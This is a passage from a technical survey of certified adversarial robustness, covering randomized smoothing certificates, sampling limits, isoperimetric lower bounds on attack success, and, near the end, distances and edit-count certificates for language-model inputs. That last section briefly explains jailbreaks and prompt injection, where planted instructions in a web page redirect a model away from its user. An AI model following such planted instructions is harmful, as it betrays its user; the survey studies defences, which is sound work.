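The same argument limits how far an attacker can reduce the class's share of the votes. After a perturbation of size δ, that share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ). *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) starts from this formula. In the example, the guaranteed share is 87% after a perturbation of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.58.

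Applying Φ⁻¹ before dividing gives a much larger radius. Without it, the slope of the vote share can be as high as 0.4/σ, which is 1.6 at σ = 0.25. The vote share exceeds one half by 0.49, so the radius is only 0.49/1.6 = 0.31.

Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the bound depends only on p, σ and the size of the perturbation, not on the network's architecture. It therefore works for transformers, whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant, and for networks whose product bounds are too large to be useful. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.25, Delattre and colleagues calculated a product bound of about 3 trillion. Smoothing the same network with σ = 0.25 gives a score whose Lipschitz constant is at most 4.

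The certificate is exact if the base classifier's decision boundary is flat. At a distance of 0.58 from a flat boundary, 99% of noisy copies with σ = 0.25 stay on the correct side. No method can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone, because the boundary might be flat.

### The limit set by sampling

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. With n unanimous votes, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which limits the radius however robust the classifier is. At 99.9% confidence, the limits are:

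| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96.6% | 1.83σ | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds only about half of σ to the largest radius that can be certified. This limit can produce misleading zeros in published results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 35.3% at a radius of 0.75 and 0% at 1.0. No radius above 0.80 could be certified with that many copies, so the zero is not evidence that an attack with a budget of 1.0 would succeed.

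The number of samples can also determine a reported median. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* used 200 noisy copies of each input. For one dataset and model, the median certified radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 were 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826. These are the largest radii that 200 unanimous votes can certify, so at least half of the inputs reached the maximum, and the medians do not show how much larger the true radii were.

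### What the guarantee covers

The 0.1% failure probability is the chance, for each image, that the random noise produces a lower bound above the true p, which would make the radius too large. Across 10,000 images, about ten such errors could occur on average. An overstated radius doesn't imply that an attack exists within it, so the 0.1% is not an attack success rate.

Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that reducing it takes many more copies. When the vote is unanimous, however, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. Still, no finite number of copies reduces the failure probability to zero.

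The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base network. Suppose the base network misclassifies a small region of inputs close to an image. An attacker who moves the image into that region fools the base network, but few noisy copies land there, so the smoothed classifier's vote hardly changes. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee if the base network is deployed without noise.

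A deployed system must also take its vote over a finite number of noisy copies, whereas the ideal classifier uses infinitely many. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard prediction procedure, which declines to answer if the vote is too close. In the example with a radius of 0.58, a perturbation of 0.55 could reduce the winning share to 55%, and a system that used 100 copies would then usually decline to answer. The certificate rules out a change in the ideal classifier's answer, but an attacker may still be able to cause refusals.

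Filtering the noisy copies can invalidate the radius. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten copies. If 90% of the remaining copies receive the same label, the probability that a copy is both kept and given that label is 9%. The smoothing proof limits how fast the 9% can change but doesn't limit the 90% in the same way, so putting 0.9 into the formula can give a false certificate. The paper shows that a valid certificate can use the joint probabilities of being kept and receiving each label.

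### Choosing and tolerating the noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier classifies noisy images correctly. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 13.9, about 24 times the radius of 0.58. Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell sharply when the base network had been trained only on clean images.

One solution is to train the classifier on noisy images. Another is to remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised images can differ considerably from the originals because the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately. They therefore search for noise that makes the denoised image hard to classify, and train the classifier on the resulting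 images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate denoiser. Its network, rRCM, first learns similar representations for versions of an image with different amounts of noise, and then learns to classify the images.

More noise permits larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of an existing denoising method, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 86.6% to 48.0% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 57.0% to 32.2%. But at σ = 1 the classifier still certified 4.9% of images at a radius of 2, which is beyond the sampling limit for σ = 0.25.

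Sun and colleagues let a second network choose σ for each image. An attacker might change that choice, so they smooth the second network too and certify that its choice stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added. Their proof relies on the Lipschitz form of the certificate.

The adaptive system certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images at the smaller radius (49.5%) but none at the larger one, which was beyond its sampling limit. The adaptive system is therefore a compromise for users who need both small and large radii.

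### Certified results and their cost

The table gives certified accuracies for two of the strongest methods from 2025. "Denoiser" is Hedayatnia and colleagues' method.

| Test set | ℓ2 radius | rRCM | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 64.0% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 51.2% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 32.6% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4% | 62.8% |
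| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 39.2% | 46.6% |

The denoiser's ImageNet results come from only 100 test images, so the 64% has a sampling error of about 9 percentage points either way. The other results use 500 images. Clean accuracy is 79%, so the 64% limits the attack success rate to 19% on those 100 images.

Results for the same method also vary between papers. Lei and colleagues measured 41.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 for a standard diffusion denoiser with an existing classifier, while Sun and colleagues measured 52.4% and Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 54%. The three groups used different classifiers and test images. The comparison with the ellipsoid classifier listed DensePure, the older method, at 67.0%, but it reached only 38.4% when Lei and colleagues ran it with a classifier the same size as their own. A ten-point difference between papers may therefore have little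 to do with the smoothing method.

Certification is slow. On ImageNet, the larger rRCM network takes 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 copies on an A800 GPU. A smaller version takes 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and certifies 45.2% at a radius of 1.0. The standard diffusion denoiser takes 3 minutes 52 seconds with 10,000 copies. Hedayatnia and colleagues change only how the classifier is trained, so their certificates should take about as long to compute with the same hardware and model sizes. On CIFAR-10, rRCM takes 16 seconds per image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 copies each at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

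Lin and colleagues speed up certification by up to 494 times on small devices by approximating the network as linear around the image and sampling from a distribution fitted to the approximate scores. The confidence bound covers only the sampling from the fitted distribution, not the error in the approximation, so these certificates are not directly comparable with those based on the network's own predictions.

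Brau and colleagues stress that a Lipschitz network needs only one run per image. Its guarantee also does not depend on sampling. But on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, the Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images, compared with 51.2% for rRCM, which uses added noise.

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies higher accuracy than rRCM at small radii and lower accuracy at larger ones. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 68.6% at 72/255 (0.28), compared with about 78% and 72% for rRCM, interpolated from its published results. At 108/255 (0.42), LipNeXt certifies 55.8%, while rRCM certifies 61.4% even at 0.5. Smoothing therefore appears to overtake the Lipschitz network at a radius between 0.14 and 0.28. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because Lei and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ, while LipNeXt's three results come from one network.

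### Why attacks do worse than the certificate allows

In the smoothing proof, the worst case is a base classifier whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. Delattre and colleagues studied smoothed classifiers that average the base network's probabilities instead of its votes, when those probabilities have a Lipschitz constant L. A probability then rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of at least 1/L, so the worst case is a ramp instead of a jump. The attacker has to move the input farther to reduce the average to one half.

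For example, if σ = 0.12 and the average probability is 0.9, the standard radius is 0.154. With L = 4, a value Delattre and colleagues use for illustration, the worst-case ramp gives a radius of about 0.180, which is 17% larger. The advantage shrinks as σ grows or the average probability approaches 1.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, and compared certified accuracy with accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Taking the network's smoothness into account brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack. They conclude that ignoring smoothness explains part of the gap between the two, but don't quantify how much. They also say the attack probably overstated robustness because it did not target the smoothed classifier directly. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from a weak attack.

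The adjusted radii are approximations, not certificates. Delattre and colleagues estimate L by searching for steep slopes, which can miss the steepest one, and they evaluate the smoothed score's constant only at the image, not throughout the surrounding ball. A valid upper bound on L would remove the first problem. For LiResNet trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the product bound is 6, which would reduce the radius in the example to 0.166. For ResNet-110, the product bound is so large that it would eliminate the improvement.

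### Attacks measured in ℓ∞

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise naturally gives ℓ2 certificates and that other norms call for other noise distributions. Converting the ℓ2 radius as before, with d values in the input, gives an ℓ∞ radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

Gaussian smoothing cannot guarantee more than this from p and σ alone. If the base classifier has a flat boundary and gives every pixel value equal weight, an attacker who changes every value by this amount reaches the boundary exactly.

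For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would need to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel. Larger images contain more redundancy, which helps a network average out noise, but current results are far from a radius of 12.2. The denoiser has a certified accuracy of 29% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which covers ℓ∞ changes of less than 2/255. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, where Sun and colleagues' adaptive system certifies about 9% of images.

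Changing the noise distribution does not remove the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a fixed radius and vote lead, any noise that gives an ℓ∞ guarantee for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d for almost all pixels. Their theorem covers certificates that treat the base classifier as a black box, so a method that uses more information about the network, such as the bound propagation behind the ℓ∞ certificates described earlier, can avoid this limit.

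## Bounds that guarantee an attack exists

Some theorems give lower bounds on attack success, in contrast to the upper bounds from the certificates above. They prove that many inputs must lie close to a decision boundary, no matter how the classifier is trained. Most combine a geometric property of Gaussian distributions with an assumption about how the data are generated.

### Gaussian isoperimetry

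Let z be a vector of d numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and let A be any set of vectors that contains z with probability one half. The expanded set contains every vector within distance t of A. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proved in the 1970s, it contains z with probability at least Φ(t), which is 84% for t = 1 and 97.7% for t = 2. More generally, a set with probability Φ(a) expands to one with probability at least Φ(a + t). Half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat surface, grow most slowly and meet this bound exactly.

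A distance of 2 becomes smaller relative to the length of a typical z as the dimension d grows, although d does not appear in the formula. That length is about √d, or 100 in 10,000 dimensions, so a move of 2% of it is enough to reach A from all but 2.3% of the space.

### From latent vectors to images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g turns a Gaussian latent vector z into an image g(z), as many image-producing neural networks do. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the generator, not of the classifier. For a classifier that assigns half of the images to each of two classes, the argument is as follows:

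1. Let A and B be the sets of latent vectors whose images the classifier assigns to the first and second class. Each has probability one half.
2. Expand B by a distance of ε/L. The result has probability at least Φ(ε/L), and B accounts for one half, so at least Φ(ε/L) − 1/2 of the latent vectors are in A and within ε/L of B.
3. The same holds with A and B exchanged. In total, at least 2Φ(ε/L) − 1 of the latent vectors are within ε/L of the other class.
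4. Moving a latent vector by ε/L changes its image by at most ε.

An attacker with budget ε can therefore change the prediction for at least

2Φ(ε/L) − 1

of the images, which is 68% at ε = L and 95% at ε = 2L. With more classes, the bound is the sum of Φ(aᵢ + ε/L) − Φ(aᵢ) over the classes, where Φ(aᵢ) is the share of images outside class i. For equally common classes, this gives the following minimum shares:

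| ε/L | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 37% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 63% | 83% |
| 1 | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 95% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

A small Lipschitz constant protects a classifier, but in a generator it makes attacks easier because it places images of different classes close together. These results are consistent because a 1-Lipschitz classifier would have small margins on such data, and no sound certificate could give more than 32% of the images a radius above L.

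The classes must also be reasonably balanced. If a classifier assigns 99% of images to one class, the bound at ε = L falls from 68% to 9%. If it assigns every image to that class, no attack can change its output.

The two-class bound is exact if the boundary is flat in the latent space and the generator stretches every distance by a factor of exactly L. Other boundaries can leave far more latent vectors close to the other class. Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard that divides the latent space into cubes with sides of length 1 and assigns neighbouring cubes to opposite classes. With 100 latent dimensions, over 99% of the latent vectors lie within 0.05 of the other class, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

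They also prove that one perturbation can often fool two classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and neither assigns more than 45% of them to any class, then at ε = 2L at least 73% of images have a perturbation that changes both predictions. An attacker could therefore develop a perturbation on a substitute network, although the theorem does not show how to find one that works on both.

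### The limit compared with real classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues tested the theory on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions and attacked classifiers on the images it generated. The table gives the distance at which a quarter of the predictions change, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or image. In the middle column, the perturbed images are restricted to those the generator can produce.

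| Dataset | Classifier | Latent vector | Generated images only | Any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

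Isoperimetry implies that, with ten equal classes, at least a quarter of latent vectors lie within 0.158 of another class. Their typical length is 10, which gives the limit of 1.6%. The measured latent distances are two to five times smaller, so isoperimetry alone predicts them fairly well.

For unrestricted changes to the image, the CIFAR-10 limit is 50 times the distance measured for the adversarially trained network and 500 times the distance for the ordinary one. If the limit scales proportionally with the distance, the theorem guarantees success on only about 0.6% of images at the budget where attacks on the adversarially trained network change 25% of predictions. The lower bound is therefore correct but of little use for forecasting attack success.

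### Do real images come from a smooth generator?

Well-separated classes require a steep generator. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that a generator needs a Lipschitz constant of at least

σ·exp(D²/(8σ²))

to turn Gaussian latent vectors into an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart. For D = 6σ, the constant is at least 90σ. With a budget of σ, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues then guarantees success on at most 0.9% of inputs, although the true rate for a boundary midway between the means is 2.3%. At D = 10σ, the constant exceeds 260,000σ and the guarantee practically disappears.

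If an empty gap separates the classes, no generator with a finite Lipschitz constant can match the data exactly. Suppose two equally common classes are a distance D apart and the generator's constant is D/2. The isoperimetric bound implies that an attacker with ε = D/2 can change the prediction for at least 68% of the generated images. On the real data, however, a classifier that picks the nearer class is safe against every budget below D/2. The two results are compatible because the generator's distribution differs from the real one. By the theorem of Salmona and colleagues, the probabilities they assign to some set of images must differ by at least 34 percentage points.

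Fawzi and colleagues allow for an imperfect generator in a separate theorem. It measures the generator's error by the Wasserstein distance w, the average distance generated images would have to move to turn their distribution into the real one. With two equal classes, the average distance from a real image to the decision boundary is at most 0.80·L + w. The theorem still holds in the example with the gap, but w is then too large for the bound to rule out a robust classifier.

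Realistic pictures don't show that a generator has a small Lipschitz constant. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models, which build an image in many steps, could reproduce separated groups while the network used at each step kept a relatively small constant. The full chain of steps can still have a large constant, just as the product of many moderate layer norms can be large.

The generator's constant is also hard to measure. Fawzi and colleagues estimated it by using gradient ascent on 100 latent vectors to find how far a small change in each could move the generated image. Gradient ascent can miss the largest change, which would make the constant too small and the guaranteed attack success too high. The guarantee, like a certificate, therefore requires an upper bound on the constant.

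### Changes that alter the true class

The isoperimetric bound applies to every rule that divides images into classes, including the correct one. If the two true classes are equally common and the generator has Lipschitz constant L, at least 68% of images lie within L of an image in the other class. An attacker who can change an image by that much might turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

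The definition of attack success used so far assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label. Under the theorem's conditions, this assumption fails for many images at the budgets where the bound is large. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if small perturbations cannot fool human vision, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space.

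Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoid the problem by comparing the prediction with the true label of the perturbed image. They also use a separate generator for each class, so the classes can be far apart. Let eᵢ be the classifier's error rate on class i without an attack, and Lᵢ a local Lipschitz constant for that class's generator that holds for all but a share δ of latent vectors. Expanding the set of misclassified latent vectors gives

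error under attack ≥ average of Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ,

where the average weights each class by its frequency. If every class has an error rate of 5%, ε equals every Lᵢ and δ is negligible, the error under attack is at least 26%. The attack success rate is then at least (26 − 5)/95, or about 22%.

This bound is zero for a classifier that makes no errors, because there is no misclassified set to expand. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) avoids this limitation by relating the lowest possible error under attack to the optimal transport cost of moving one class's distribution onto the other's. For example, if a cat image and a dog image are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where the classifier must get one of them wrong, even if it classifies both originals correctly.

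### How much robustness is possible?

Zhang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants of two sets of generators, one for MNIST digits and one for images from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For each of 1,000 latent vectors, they sampled 2,000 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 and recorded the steepest change. They used a value that covered 99.9% of the latent vectors as the estimate. The estimates included 7.8 for the digit 3, 10.3 for the digit 4, 10.4 for hartebeests and 14.5 for jeeps.

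A single generator for all ten digits had a larger constant, 27.01, because it also had to cover the differences between digits. Zhang and colleagues report that, with this constant, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous at ℓ2 budgets below 3. That is true of the simplified formulas in the 2018 paper, but the exact formula for ten equal classes still guarantees that an attack with a budget of 3 can change about 18% of predictions.

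The next table compares the theoretical limits with the best robust accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured with PGD attacks on networks trained on the generated images. The limits assume error rates of at least 1.5% for every digit and 15% for every ImageNet class, close to the error rates of the best robust networks. The last two columns convert the accuracies into attack success rates.

| Generated images | ℓ2 budget | Robust accuracy, at most | Best measured | Attack success implied by the limit, at least | Measured attack success |
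|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% | 0.7% | 14.1% |
| Digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% | 1.3% | 39.4% |
| ImageNet classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% | 3.8% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |

Sampling underestimates the generators' Lipschitz constants, so the true limits on robust accuracy should be higher than the table shows, and further from the measured results. Isoperimetry therefore accounts for only a small part of the measured attack success on these images.

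Zhang and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples that the generators could produce. The networks were much more robust to these than to unrestricted attacks, and their accuracy came closer to the theoretical limit, especially on the ImageNet classes. Most of the vulnerability therefore appears to involve images that the generators cannot produce, though the restricted search is difficult and may have missed some examples.

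Other researchers measured the same effect without a generator. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) searched a chosen collection of sets for one that contains a given share of the data and grows least when expanded. If even that set grows quickly, every classifier with an error rate equal to that share must be vulnerable. The paper concluded that this property, known as concentration of measure, is not the sole reason image classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched among half-spaces, found higher limits on robustness, and concluded that concentration is not the main cause, at least on the image datasets it tested.

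Results can be quite different on artificial data. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) trained networks on points from high-dimensional spheres, where an isoperimetric theorem applies exactly. The average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for each network's error rate, so those networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that limits for real images must also account for the labels. A set that expands slowly may be an unrealistic set of errors, for example if its images have obvious labels. Excluding such sets would lower the limit on robust accuracy and explain more of the gap.

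Part of the gap may also come from the difficulty of learning. Prach and Lampert proved that exponentially many training examples are always enough if the inputs are bounded and an ℓ∞-robust classifier exists, but no method can succeed with far fewer in their construction with the tiny last coordinate. Learning is easier with Gaussian data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) considers classifiers for which the share of inputs within a distance r of the boundary is at most K·r. It proves that learning a classifier that does about as well under attack as the best of these takes nearly the same running time as learning without an attacker.

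### Attackers restricted to a few directions

Some attacks succeed even when they can change an image in only a small set of directions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack that succeeded on over 98.6% of ImageNet images by perturbing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. To explain such results, they proved a lower bound that depends on the classifier's score function, not on a generator.

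Their attacker can move an input only within a subspace V, which is a set of allowed directions and all their combinations. The fooling rate is the share of inputs in one predicted class that the attacker can move into the other class with an ℓ2 change of at most ε. The bound uses these quantities:

- m(x) is the score at x divided by its slope there. It equals the distance to the boundary if the slope stays constant.
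- α measures how well V lines up with the steepest direction. For all but a share δ of inputs, the part of that direction lying in V has length at least α, where 1 would mean perfect alignment.
- β is a minimum slope that holds for all but a share γ of inputs.
- H is the Lipschitz constant of the score's gradient, which limits how fast the slope can change.

If ε is at most αβ/H, the average fooling rate is at least

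P(m(x) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ,

where P is the probability for a random input from the attacked class. To see why, suppose the attacker moves a distance ε in the best direction within V. If the slope stayed constant, the score would fall by at least αε times the slope. A changing slope can reduce this fall by at most Hε²/2, which is no more than half of it when ε is at most αβ/H. The score therefore falls by at least αε/2 times the slope, which takes it to zero if m(x) ≤ αε/2.

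A certificate needs a maximum slope, while this theorem needs a minimum slope that persists around the input.

For a linear classifier H is zero, so the factor of 2 disappears. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and the boundary passes through the origin. In a random k-dimensional subspace, α is close to √(k/d), and the fooling rate is about

2Φ(ε·√(k/d)) − 1.

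With d = 10,000, an unrestricted attacker needs ε = 1 to reach 68% success, which matches the isoperimetric bound. An attacker restricted to 100 random dimensions, 1% of the total, needs ε = 10, which is still only a tenth of the typical input length.

Attackers can do better by choosing the directions. If the gradients at different inputs are similar, their main shared directions form a small subspace with a large α. For example, if these directions account for 90% of the gradients' variation, at least 87% of inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more. A single direction may even work for most inputs. An earlier version of the paper proves this for inputs spread uniformly through a ball. With 784 dimensions and a radius of 1, moving every input by 0.2 in any one direction pushes at least 98% of them out of the ball.

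Dohmatob and colleagues proved that some networks whose weights are random or have barely changed from their initial values meet the conditions of a related theorem, but they could not extend the proof to fully trained networks. In experiments on a trained classifier of the digits 0 and 8, they calculated the bound by assuming a constant slope, and PGD attacks achieved at least the predicted fooling rates. This supports using the formula to predict fooling rates, but the constant slope is not proved for that network. The fooling rate counts changed predictions without checking the true labels, so it is close to an attack success rate only if the classifier is accurate and the perturbations preserve the correct class.

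### Why random noise can be harmless

An image can be close to a decision boundary even though random noise almost never pushes it across. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ crosses it with probability Φ(−r/σ). Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate that a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 implies a boundary at r = 0.23. The noise is typically 5.54 long, about 24 times that distance, but it rarely crosses the boundary because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary.

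Isoperimetry extends part of this result to every classifier. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of a misclassified point. This guarantee doesn't require a generator, because the tester adds the Gaussian noise. It applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original image.

Ford and colleagues compared the flat-boundary prediction with the nearest errors that PGD found for original images. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Individual images can also differ greatly from the prediction. For one panda photograph, the noise results predicted an error towards the class "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack found an error towards a different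 class at only 0.024.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around an input with n numbers. If R is at least r, such noise crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability at most

½·(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to ten times as large as the smallest attack, this is at most one in ten million.

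They then built a model in which a classifier is accurate and robust to random noise but easy to attack. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2s apart, neither class is too concentrated in any part of its ball, and a flat boundary lies midway between the centres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to the flat slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, so nearly all inputs are about s from the boundary. With 3,072 dimensions, s = 0.1 and uniform data, the classifier misclassifies fewer than one input in a million. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.2 succeeds on almost every input, but random perturbations from a ball of radius 0.2 cause errors at most 0.002% of the time.

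However, the centres of the two balls are only 0.2 apart, so shifting every input of one class by 0.2 towards the other moves the first ball exactly onto the second. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.2 can therefore turn an input into a genuine member of the other class. As with Fawzi and colleagues' bound, there is no guarantee that the true class stays the same.

Sutton and colleagues extend the result to other data distributions and to boundaries that are Lipschitz deformations of a plane. Their lower bound on attack success requires most inputs to be near the plane and the deformation to be small for most inputs. The Lipschitz condition is needed only to show that random noise is harmless.

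Random perturbations can fail to reveal the vulnerability only if there is a gap between the data and the boundary. When the two classes fill half-balls that touch along their flat faces, random perturbations from a ball of radius 1 change at least 12% of predictions in the limit of high dimension. With any fixed gap, the share of changed predictions falls exponentially towards zero as the dimension grows.

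Sutton and colleagues tested these predictions by training a network for each pair of classes in three datasets. They attacked each image along a single gradient direction, with ℓ2 changes of up to 5, and recorded the smallest change that succeeded. For each image they could attack, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii that were multiples of that change's size. The table gives median results on test images. The noise columns show the share of attackable images whose classification changed under at least one random perturbation.

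| Dataset | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |

On ImageNet, an existing ResNet-50 was vulnerable to the attack on 94.2% of images, and noise up to ten times as large changed the prediction for only 2.5% of those.

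The results confirm that random testing can miss nearby adversarial examples, but they do not fit a flat boundary at the measured distance. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the attack size, 2,000 random tries should succeed on at most 0.02% of images according to the formula, but they succeeded on 40.6%. The boundary may curve towards the image, or the attack may have overestimated the distance by following only one direction. A flat boundary at about 60% of the measured distance would explain the CIFAR-10 result.

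The two groups also disagreed about training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it increased the average distance to the nearest error, while Sutton and colleagues found that it reduced vulnerability little and accuracy a lot. Their different measures may explain part of the disagreement. The share of images that an attacker can change with a budget of 5 may stay high even if the typical attack must be larger.

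Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples as the dimension n grows. This is true when the noise used to find a nearby boundary has a fixed total length. Randomized smoothing instead fixes the scale of the noise added to each input value, so the total length of the noise grows with √n. A flat boundary at a given distance then changes the prediction for the same share of noisy copies in any dimension, so the number of copies needed to estimate that share does not grow with the size of the image.

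## Language models, prompts and jailbreaks

The bounds so far mostly concern attackers who make small changes to images, but an attacker who targets a language model can often write the whole input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

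The Lipschitz argument also applies to text. Brau and colleagues point out that its derivation requires neither an ℓp norm nor images. But it is useful only with a distance that places the attacks that matter close to the original input, and researchers have not agreed on one for prompts.

### Distances between texts

Luo and colleagues note that the usual Lipschitz constant does not directly apply to text. Letters are discrete, so they cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can change by 1/255. Texts also differ in length, so one cannot subtract one text from another and take a norm.

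Language models turn text into a sequence of token vectors. Distances between vectors can be arbitrarily small, so a certificate can guarantee robustness within a radius around a vector. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing errors in transformers that process text, gives such a radius around the model's internal representation of each repaired example. The certificate covers every vector within the radius, including vectors that no text produces.

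However, an attacker types characters, and even one edit can change the representation a lot. Inserting a word at the start of a 100-word text shifts every later word by one position. If the vector at each position changes by 1, the total ℓ2 change is about 10. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover edits of any size.

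The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, compares the texts themselves by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. It is exact and easy to compute, but it reflects differences in meaning poorly. Replacing one letter turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", which reverses the correct label, while a faithful paraphrase can take fifty edits. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a syntactic surrogate for attacks that preserve meaning.

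### Certificates that count edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents the first Lipschitz certificate for edit distance. Its method, LipsLev, covers convolutional classifiers that read one character at a time. Following an edit through the network requires a distance between sequences of vectors that may have different lengths. For any alignment of two sequences, LipsLev adds the distances between paired vectors to the norms of the unpaired ones, and it defines the distance between the sequences as the smallest such total.

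The constant is again a product over the layers:

1. One edit changes the sequence of character embeddings by at most E, the largest length of any embedding or distance between any two.
2. A convolution uses each character's vector in several outputs, each time with a different weight matrix. It can therefore multiply the distance by at most the sum of those matrices' norms. ReLU does not increase it.
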